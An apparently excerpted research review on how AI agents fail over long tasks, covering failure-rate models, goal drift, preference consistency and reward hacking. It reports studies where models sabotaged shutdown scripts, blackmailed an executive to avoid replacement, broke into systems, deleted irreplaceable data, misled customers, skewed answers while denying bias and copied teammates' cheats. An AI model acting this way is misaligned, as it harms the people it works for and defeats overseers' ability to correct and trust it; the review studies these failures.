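AI agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. The simplest explanation is that they have a constant chance of failing per unit of work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying per unit of time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this model to data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, however long the agent takes.

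### A constant chance of failure

Under Ord's model, an agent with time horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at half of all 27-hour tasks and a quarter of all 54-hour tasks. It succeeds at 80% of tasks that are 27 × log₂(1/0.8) = 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours, long.

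The model would hold if a long task were a chain of steps and a mistake in any one of them made the whole task fail. It also implies that an agent that has worked for 20 hours without failing is no less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. A later experiment, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), recorded 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length. A constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. In the other eight, success rates fell more abruptly, and strong AI models succeeded almost every time up to some critical length.

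METR's own data fit less well. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. A constant rate predicts a factor of about three. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, $k$:

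$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

When $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. When $k$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two versions give very different predictions for tasks it should complete reliably:

| Chance of success | Task length if the failure rate is constant | Task length if $k$ = 0.6 |
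|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 25% | 54 hours | 86 hours |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a falling failure rate can't establish what happens during a run, such as whether an agent that survives the early stages has understood the task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a 50% chance of failing on each day's work in the other half. It completes 75% of one-day tasks and 62.5% of two-day tasks. The risk of failure therefore appears to fall from 25% on the first day to 17% on the second, although it stays constant within each task. The apparent risk falls because many of the runs on hard tasks have already failed by the second day. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote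 to his original paper.

### What a time horizon leaves out

Agents are staying competent for longer. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as METR estimated then.

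The number of hours is less certain than the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the same applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

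This growth is evidence of coherence within a run, at least in the runs that succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task has to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent that forgot what it was doing every few minutes could not finish many of these. But an agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the horizon doesn't show how it fails.

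Suppose two agents each complete half of all 27-hour tasks. One has an even chance on every task, while the other always completes the same half and always fails the rest. Their success curves could be identical at every task length, but if each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, the first agent's error-incoherence at 27 hours is 0.5 and the second's is 0. Ord's model doesn't distinguish between them either, because it assumes that something goes wrong at a steady rate without specifying whether it's the same thing each time.

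Repeated runs can distinguish the two agents, and METR normally runs each task six times. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two thirds of its failures would come from tasks it never completed, and its error-incoherence would be about 0.17. Assuming even odds makes this an upper estimate in one respect, because mixed tasks contribute the most variance at even odds. But having only six attempts per task makes failures look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail all six attempts about a quarter of the time.

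The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which found that all attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of runs. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent. Mehta's coding agents also mostly got the same result on every attempt at a given bug. Together, these findings suggest that many failures on long tasks are predictable from the task, whether the cause is a wrong goal, a missing skill or a faulty test.

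Zhao also uses repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within a task. If each task has a constant failure rate, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. The chance that both shorter runs succeed should then equal the chance of success on a task twice as long, even if tasks differ in difficulty. For the five strongest models in an older set of METR's data, two shorter runs both succeeded more often than one run on a task twice as long. Taken at face value, this means the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, as it would if mistakes compounded.

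The result assumes that runs don't share problems such as a faulty server, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In newer data, the finding disappears when Zhao uses only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. Difficulty might also grow faster than human time for reasons unrelated to compounding. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, many times each, to separate these explanations.

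### Running a simulated business

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench (2025) to be a long task made of easy steps. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices, tracking deliveries and paying a small daily fee. The challenge is to keep doing these things over a run that can produce more than 20 million tokens of text.

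The strongest models at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops they rarely recovered from. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated a delivery as having arrived when it had not, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, the model concluded that someone was stealing the money and tried to report it to the FBI.

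Each model attempted the same business several times, so the spread in final wealth measures consistency across runs. The transcripts also show a loss of coherence within the bad runs. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a run collapsed and when the agent's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, filled up. This makes it less likely that runs collapsed because important information had been pushed out of the window, but an agent can also lose track of information that is still in it.

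Later versions are harder, and newer models do much better on them. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to overcharge, and scores the agent by its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines. By early 2026, the best models turned $500 into several thousand dollars on average. An average can hide an occasional collapse, so the improvement is better evidence of competence than of what failures remain. Some of the problems that Andon Labs then reported were goal-directed rather than incoherent, with Claude Opus 4.6 misleading suppliers and customers in pursuit of profit.

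### Measures of reliability

Several groups have tried to turn observations like these into general measures. The names of these measures can be misleading, because "variance" and "consistency" may refer to differences between tasks, between runs or between the steps of a run.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, which would take a human from under five minutes to more than two hours. The study collected 23,392 runs, with three attempts at each task under each of two agent designs. One of its measures, the variance amplification factor, at first appears to test the hot mess hypothesis directly. It was at least 2.37 for the stronger models and at most 1.26 for the middling ones.

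But the factor doesn't measure error-incoherence, because a model can score highly even if it behaves identically in every run. Khanal and colleagues calculate each model's success rate on every task, then divide the variance of those rates among long tasks by the variance among short tasks. Suppose a model completes the same 90% of short tasks and the same 50% of long ones in every run, and always fails the rest. The variances are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the factor is 2.8, although the model's error-incoherence is zero. A weaker model that always completes the same 60% of short tasks and 10% of long ones would score 0.4. Strong models score highly because they can do some long tasks and not others, while weak models fail nearly all of them. Khanal and colleagues therefore call a high factor a sign of capability, not instability.

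The same study also measures coherence within a run. It records a "meltdown" when an agent suddenly starts to use its tools in a disorganised order, which a program detects as a sudden rise in the entropy of the last five tool calls. Up to 19% of the stronger models' runs contained a meltdown by this definition, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to more ambitious plans. They set the threshold by comparing it with meltdowns that people had labelled, but the measure would still miss some of the loops seen in Vending-Bench, because an agent that calls the same tool again and again has an entropy of zero. It could also count a sensible change of plan as a meltdown.

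The effect of task length varied greatly with the kind of work. In programming, the average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A trend measured only on software tasks may therefore not hold for other kinds of work.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that do compare repeated runs of the same task. Outcome consistency measures whether the agent gets the same result, success or failure, every time. If it fails in a share $p$ of its runs, the score for that task is $(1-2p)^2$, which is 1 when all runs end alike and 0 when half succeed. Trajectory consistency measures whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the team found that large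 gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability, a score that combines consistency with robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence.

Outcome consistency and error-incoherence can give opposite impressions of the same agent. The agent that steals money in one run out of a hundred has an error-incoherence of 0.99, but its outcome consistency is 0.96, close to perfect, because nearly all its runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score for a related reason, since an average would hide a rare disaster.

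Trajectory consistency also needs careful interpretation, because it compares separate runs and doesn't measure whether the steps within one run fit together. An agent that always cheats on a test but finds a different way each time would score low, even though its aim never changes. A high score doesn't show that an agent has a wrong aim, since it could open the same files in the same order every time and then make the same careless mistake.

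### How one mistake leads to others

An agent can lose coherence in several ways within a single run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, mentions agents that silently drift, forget earlier commitments or contradict themselves. Telling these failures apart requires reading the run step by step.

The most detailed study of this kind is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* by Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026). The team collected 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, operated a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning the first decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from a solution. After that mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% of runs they never noticed the mistake.

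Whether agents recovered from a mistake depended on their environment. Agents on software tasks often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failed tests led them to correct course. Agents working in a terminal were more likely to notice that something was wrong but remain stuck. The most common mistakes were invalid actions, such as commands that could not work, but these mostly resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. Agents could also succeed at a task while doing serious harm. One that ran out of disk space passed its test after deleting the only copy of a long experiment to make room.

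Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Earlier mistakes may not have caused all of this difference. In some runs the agent struggles from the start and makes many mistakes, while in others it makes almost none. Pooling such runs would make mistakes cluster even if none led to another. The annotators judged that many invalid actions followed from earlier errors, which is better evidence that one mistake can lead to another.

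Errors can spread because an agent has a wrong picture of its situation. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared what agents appeared to believe at each step with the true state of the task. Agents kept taking valid actions after their overall picture had become wrong. For example, a customer-service agent that has confused two orders might correctly follow the refund procedure for the wrong one. Song and Cai confirmed that errors cluster in time, but deviations stayed bounded in finite tasks, and agents in simulated households could often abandon a mistaken belief. The experiments used a fixed seed and no random sampling, so they don't show how much repeated runs would differ.

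Longer tasks also seem to change the causes of failure. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models. As tasks grew, failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting a restriction given at the start, became dominant. Lengthening tasks this way comes closer to isolating the effect of length than comparing unrelated short and long tasks does, but each added step also gave the agent more to plan and remember, so difficulty rose with length. The study classifies what went wrong in each run but doesn't report whether another attempt would have failed for the same reason.

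An agent that forgets a restriction or acts on a false belief is being incoherent, but it may still be trying to do its assigned job. The argument about catastrophe depends more on whether the agent keeps the same goal throughout a long run.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied it with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions are to maximise profit, but news items and stakeholder messages press it to reduce emissions instead. No investment serves both goals, so the researchers can measure drift at every step by the share of money that goes to companies that don't serve the assigned goal.

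Over 30 steps of this pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The seven newer model versions, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. This is direct evidence of coherence within a run, and it suggests that agents got better at holding a goal between 2024 and 2025. However, 30 steps is a short run for current agents.

The same models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-step run by GPT-4o-mini and had them continue for ten steps with the original instructions still in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. Most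 models also varied considerably between runs, but the available stocks and messages differed too, so the variation may not all be due to chance.

Some of the apparent drift was a failure to undo earlier decisions. In a related experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Newer models took over ten steps after the switch. They put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Ambiguous instructions were another cause. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only after the researchers explicitly told it to use the entire budget, including existing holdings.

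The failures in another test are harder to explain as confusion. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Nearly all the agents tested followed one goal or the other almost perfectly, so those that failed were steadily pursuing an outdated goal taken from their own history. In the terms of the hot mess debate, this is a goal-directed failure, and for Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 it was also consistent across runs.

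Menon and colleagues point out that an agent with a harmful aim is less dangerous if it can't hold that aim for long, and that training it to resist drift would remove this protection. Such training might also make the agent harder to correct.

### Runs that look purposeful but end differently

Feedback from earlier errors can produce runs that are steady within themselves but differ from one another. Let $x_t$ be an agent's deviation from the right course after step $t$, and suppose that each step enlarges the existing deviation by a tenth and adds a new random error $e_t$:

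$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + e_t.$$

The random errors average zero and have a typical size of 1. At first they determine which way the agent moves. After 50 steps, the typical deviation is about 256, and the next step adds about 26 in the same direction, compared with a random error of about 1. Anyone who saw only this part of the run would think the agent was moving that way on purpose.

But half of the runs drift in one direction and half in the other, so their average error is zero, there is no bias, and error-incoherence is 1. Adding a systematic error of 0.1 per step in a constant direction lowers error-incoherence only to 0.91 after ten steps and 0.83 after 50, where it stays, because the feedback enlarges random and systematic errors alike. Without feedback, errors of the same size would lower it to 0.09 after 1,000 steps. Feedback could therefore be one reason why the errors that Hägele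 and colleagues measured did not become more systematic in longer runs. Song and Cai's results confirm that real deviations can't grow without limit, but for this explanation to hold, they only need to grow enough to determine how a run ends.

In the software project with the unsafe login page, an agent might decide in its first ten minutes that an outdated library is causing the failures, then spend three hours replacing it, adapting the code and fixing whatever the replacement breaks. In another run, it might blame the database and rebuild that instead. The repeated SWE-bench runs that diverged within the first few percent of their text would still have had most of their length left to pursue an early mistake like this. Each transcript would look purposeful because the agent is acting sensibly on a mistaken belief, and in both runs it is trying to do what the company asked.

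Researchers could test how common this is by copying an agent's files and history partway through a run and letting several copies continue separately. If early mistakes lock in, copies made late in a run should end alike, even though runs from the beginning do not. Menon and colleagues ran similar handover experiments, and their results suggest that a shared history often influences what an agent does without fully determining it. Researchers could also correct the agent's mistaken belief, for instance by showing it that the library works. An agent still pursuing its assigned goal should then go back to the login page, while one pursuing a different goal would have no reason to.

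## Whether models hold stable values and preferences when asked repeatedly

Asking a model about its aims many times takes less compute than restarting a long run from the middle. Several research groups have tried repeated questioning, and their conclusions conflict, partly because varied answers are hard to interpret. A model with stable aims may still answer differently each time if the question is ambiguous or if it is indifferent between the options.

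### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models were given a series of problems and told to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that this resistance largely disappeared once the prompt said that accepting shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The original instructions were ambiguous because they conflicted, and different runs could follow different reasonable readings.

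Indifference matters most in forced choices, where a model without a preference still has to name an option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, then compared the same 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison when the scale had a fifth, neutral option.

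This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was indifferent. Developers train models to say that all lives have equal worth, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked directly. A preference weak enough only to break ties also shouldn't affect the choice when one option saves ten times as many people, yet the estimated exchange rate was ten to one. That rate comes from curves fitted to many choices, so it is less direct evidence than it seems. A better test would combine unequal numbers with a neutral option. A model that values all lives equally should then choose to save the larger group.

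Indifference can also produce consistent answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, so asking in only one order would have suggested a firm preference. Offered $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and offered $1,000, it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses a tie, and they average over both orders to correct for it. Averaging corrects for a habit of picking one letter, but it doesn't help if a weak association with a country's name breaks the tie the same way every time.

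### Asking 175 questions twenty times each

Graham and colleagues wrote questions for which neither explanation would be a good excuse. Each question is short and clear, and either the stakes are high or one answer is plainly better. The 175 questions fall into six groups:

- clear-cut values (30), such as whether it is fine to return a lost wallet but keep the cash;
- high-stakes advice (35), such as whether to drive home after four beers;
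- AI safety (30), such as what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control;
- the model's own situation (27), such as which tools it has;
- introspection (26), such as whether it has goals its developers didn't intend;
- delusion and flattery (27), such as a user who wants to leave nursing school because of a supposed healing gift.

Models give free-form answers, which can include that the question is unclear. A model that gives this answer every time counts as holding one position.

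The team collected 20 answers to each question from each model. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 together and sorted them into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The score is 0 if all the answers are compatible, 0.20 if one of the 20 contradicts the rest and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives the effective number of positions, which is 1, 1.22 and 2 in these cases.

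The 16 ordinary chat models, which ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged about 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions. A model would get that score if one of its 20 answers contradicted the rest on about three questions in ten, and it never contradicted itself on the others. The models gave 20 compatible answers on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow set of examples. Safety researchers use some of these as model organisms, deliberately misaligned models that stand in for dangerous ones. The fine-tuned models scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than the ordinary models. One had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. In earlier work, this training had made a model misbehave in unrelated conversations too. The insecure-code model averaged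 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave only one.

In one answer about unintended goals, the insecure-code model said that it always strove for power, and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. A second model was trained on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and earlier researchers reported that it had adopted his persona. But it was as likely to mention Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was, so it seems to have learned to mention him rather than to adopt his persona.

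These models seem incoherent, but intelligence can't be the reason, since all of them started from the same network. The training method is a better explanation. Adding an equal number of ordinary examples to the training data of two models with a political slant on economics returned their consistency to normal. This may help researchers build a consistently misaligned model to study, provided the mixed models keep their slant. Lost ability may explain part of the inconsistency in the two least consistent models, whose scores on a school mathematics test fell by 16 and 20 percentage points. Most of the other fine-tuned models lost almost nothing on that test but still contradicted themselves more than the ordinary models did.

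The low scores of the ordinary models are less informative. The researchers told the judge that "no contradiction" is a common answer and warned it against inventing contradictions, so the test will miss mild inconsistency. They acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent. Many of the questions also resemble cases that developers train models to handle, which favours the ordinary models. Twenty answers are too few to reveal rare behaviour. The models had no tools, and most answered with reasoning switched off or set to low effort. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether inconsistency grows with the length of reasoning, where Hägele and colleagues found their clearest trend.

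### Do a model's choices fit together?

A model could answer every question the same way each time and still have preferences that make no sense as a whole. It might always choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such cycles in the choices of 23 models among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function that gives each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

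$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ is worth one unit more than $y$ and both spreads are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

The fitted function predicted choices better as models became more capable. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, so these models rank outcomes in a fairly consistent order. Some of the improvement may come from stronger preferences rather than better-ordered ones, since cycles can arise by chance when a model is nearly indifferent between outcomes. Even so, the trend is evidence against the hot mess hypothesis.

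*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend when choices had consequences. The 20 models tested had to answer the question or begin the task they chose. More capable models had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences, including for shorter versions of tedious jobs such as alphabetical sorting.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reached a less favourable conclusion by editing the options. A model that prefers an ordinary generator to a bicycle, and an excellent generator to an ordinary one, should also prefer the excellent generator to the bicycle. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model passed on a given outcome and statement if its rate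 of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average, ranging from 10% to 80%. The lowest score came from a model without any post-training, and excluding that model raises the average to about 63%. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They could tell which version was better but didn't reliably use that judgement when comparing the outcome with something else.

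Under this pass mark, a single answer out of 20 can make a whole series of seven fail, but a model that chooses the outcome every time passes, however bad the version. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices barely changed as the outcomes improved, and it had the smallest share of series with a statistically reliable rise (58%). GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed only 25% of the time, although 86% of its series rose reliably. The pass rate therefore partly measures how decisive a model is. In these results, preferences usually move in the right direction when an option improves, but with many local reversals.

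Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with model size. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini version both with and without reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered that of GLM-4.5 by 9. In the GPT-5.4 models, then, reasoning made choices more consistent with each other. This agrees with the slight fall in error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues saw when they gave most models larger reasoning budgets.

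### Do preferences affect what models do?

A well-ordered set of preferences matters for safety only if it influences behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether it does in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the offer.

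The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Telling a model directly how important it was to do well produced better work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect differences in quality.

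The researchers conclude that elicited preferences don't act as incentives. Their evidence is good for the quality of written work, though they didn't test the most advanced models. But another of their experiments shows that outcomes can affect how well models write. When the prompt said that winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written from a prompt that mentioned no outcome. Training against helping with harm may explain this even if the models have no general desire for good outcomes.

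Models may show their preferences more readily when an answer can directly bring about the result they prefer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. Claude models often revised a figure until it crossed the threshold while insisting they were unbiased.

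In most of these tests the researchers inferred a model's values from the bias itself, so the results don't show that preferences measured elsewhere predict behaviour. In one test that does show this, models first rated how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, they were asked to pick one of two activities at random for a user, and GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the one they had rated higher. In an exploratory experiment with agents, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues describe many of their effects as small, and a small bias is much weaker than an aim that organises days of work.

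Preferences can also change with the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from one-off decisions and from strategic games. Models gave more weight to the other player's payoff and to the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) examined whether measured values stay the same when the surrounding task changes. According to Graham and colleagues, the values depended heavily on what the model was doing. Models that are consistent across runs can still be inconsistent across contexts.

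### From answers to long tasks

Of these studies, Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing a long task, by placing their questions after long extracts from software engineering logs. The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini hardly changed. This suggests that long, unrelated technical text doesn't by itself disturb a model's stated preferences. But the models had only read the logs. An agent hours into a repair has its own plans, mistakes and half-finished changes in its context, and these may influence it more than somebody else's text.

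An agent may also state its goal correctly without acting on it, as some models did in Menon and colleagues' investment fund experiment after taking over from an agent that had drifted from its goal. Conversely, a model may give five different accounts of who it is but still write insecure code every time, because its training rewarded the code and not the accounts.

Contradictory answers are stronger evidence of instability than consistent answers are of stability, at least on clear questions with high stakes. If a model answers half the time that it would copy itself to escape its developers and half the time that it wouldn't, its stated position is unstable and shouldn't be relied on. If it answers 20 times that it wouldn't, it may have a settled aim or may have learned the approved answer to a familiar question, and only its behaviour when it has the chance to escape can show which.

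Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by copying an agent at several points in a long run and asking each copy 20 times what it is trying to achieve and what it would sacrifice for it. The original would continue without seeing the questions. If the answers stay the same throughout the run and predict what the original does next, they describe an aim that guides its work. If they stay the same but don't match what the original does, repeated questioning would be a misleading measure of the agent's coherence.

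## Failures in which agents pursue an unintended aim consistently

A model's behavior when it has a chance to misbehave is better evidence of its aims than its own statements about them. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Several leading models used the affair to blackmail the executive in most of their runs.

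Suppose a model chooses blackmail in 96% of its runs. If each run is scored only as blackmail or not, the model's error-incoherence is one minus its failure rate, or 0.04. By this measure, the failure is almost entirely systematic.

But the scenario was highly contrived. A few emails supplied the threat, the secret and the deadline, and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. A high blackmail rate shows that the model acts consistently across runs of one scenario, but is little evidence of how it would act in others. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated this scenario and another in which the model could leak confidential files to a competitor. The models refused, or hedged until they reached the response limit. This is only mildly reassuring, since developers may have trained newer models on such well-known scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* says that a real test would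 need harder and less public scenarios.

In these tests the models acted against the company they worked for. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that an agent can also go wrong by serving its company too faithfully when the company's goals conflict with the law. Much of the misconduct researchers observed in 2026 was closer to this second pattern, because the agents were using forbidden means to do a job they had been assigned.

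### How training can make a cheat repeatable

Reward hacking can become a habit because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If the login repair were a training task, the line of code that rejects only the dummy user would earn the same reward as a real repair and take less work. If many training tasks have similar weaknesses, training will repeatedly reward cheating, and the model will continue to cheat in its later work.

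The model might learn a fixed trick that stops working once the test changes, or it might learn something more flexible. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that acts on what it believes its grader rewards, regardless of what its designers intended. Such a model would look for a new cheat when the old one failed, so it is a better example of an agent with an unintended aim than a model that learned a fixed trick.

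Anthropic has some direct evidence that training can produce this kind of failure. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of a cyberattack. The model was given an exercise whose answer it could get only by breaking into another company's systems. It did so in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. The cheating it learned in training had carried over to much more serious misconduct.

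Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two models built on the same pre-trained network. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on examples, took forbidden shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their entire post-training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The cheating doesn't seem to come from an inability to solve the tasks honestly. When Thaman removed easy shortcuts, such as a readable file containing the answers, cheating fell by 88% across the benchmark and the models solved as many tasks as before.

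A rate of 13.9% is far less consistent than the behavior in the blackmail tests, but the average can hide large differences between situations. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had judges decide whether each final solution was a reward hack. The judges found reward hacks in 57% of cases overall, but in 82.5% for one family of tasks and 16.3% for another. An instruction to produce only valid results lowered the overall rate by just 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

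An agent can also start cheating by chance and then cheat consistently for the rest of a run. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games that contained an exploitable flaw. Three of the five models tested found the flaw, at varying points and often after several games. Once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Someone who saw only the later games would see an agent that cheats reliably, although a slightly different start might have led to an honest run.

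### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular test inputs and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

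When they worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. If the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

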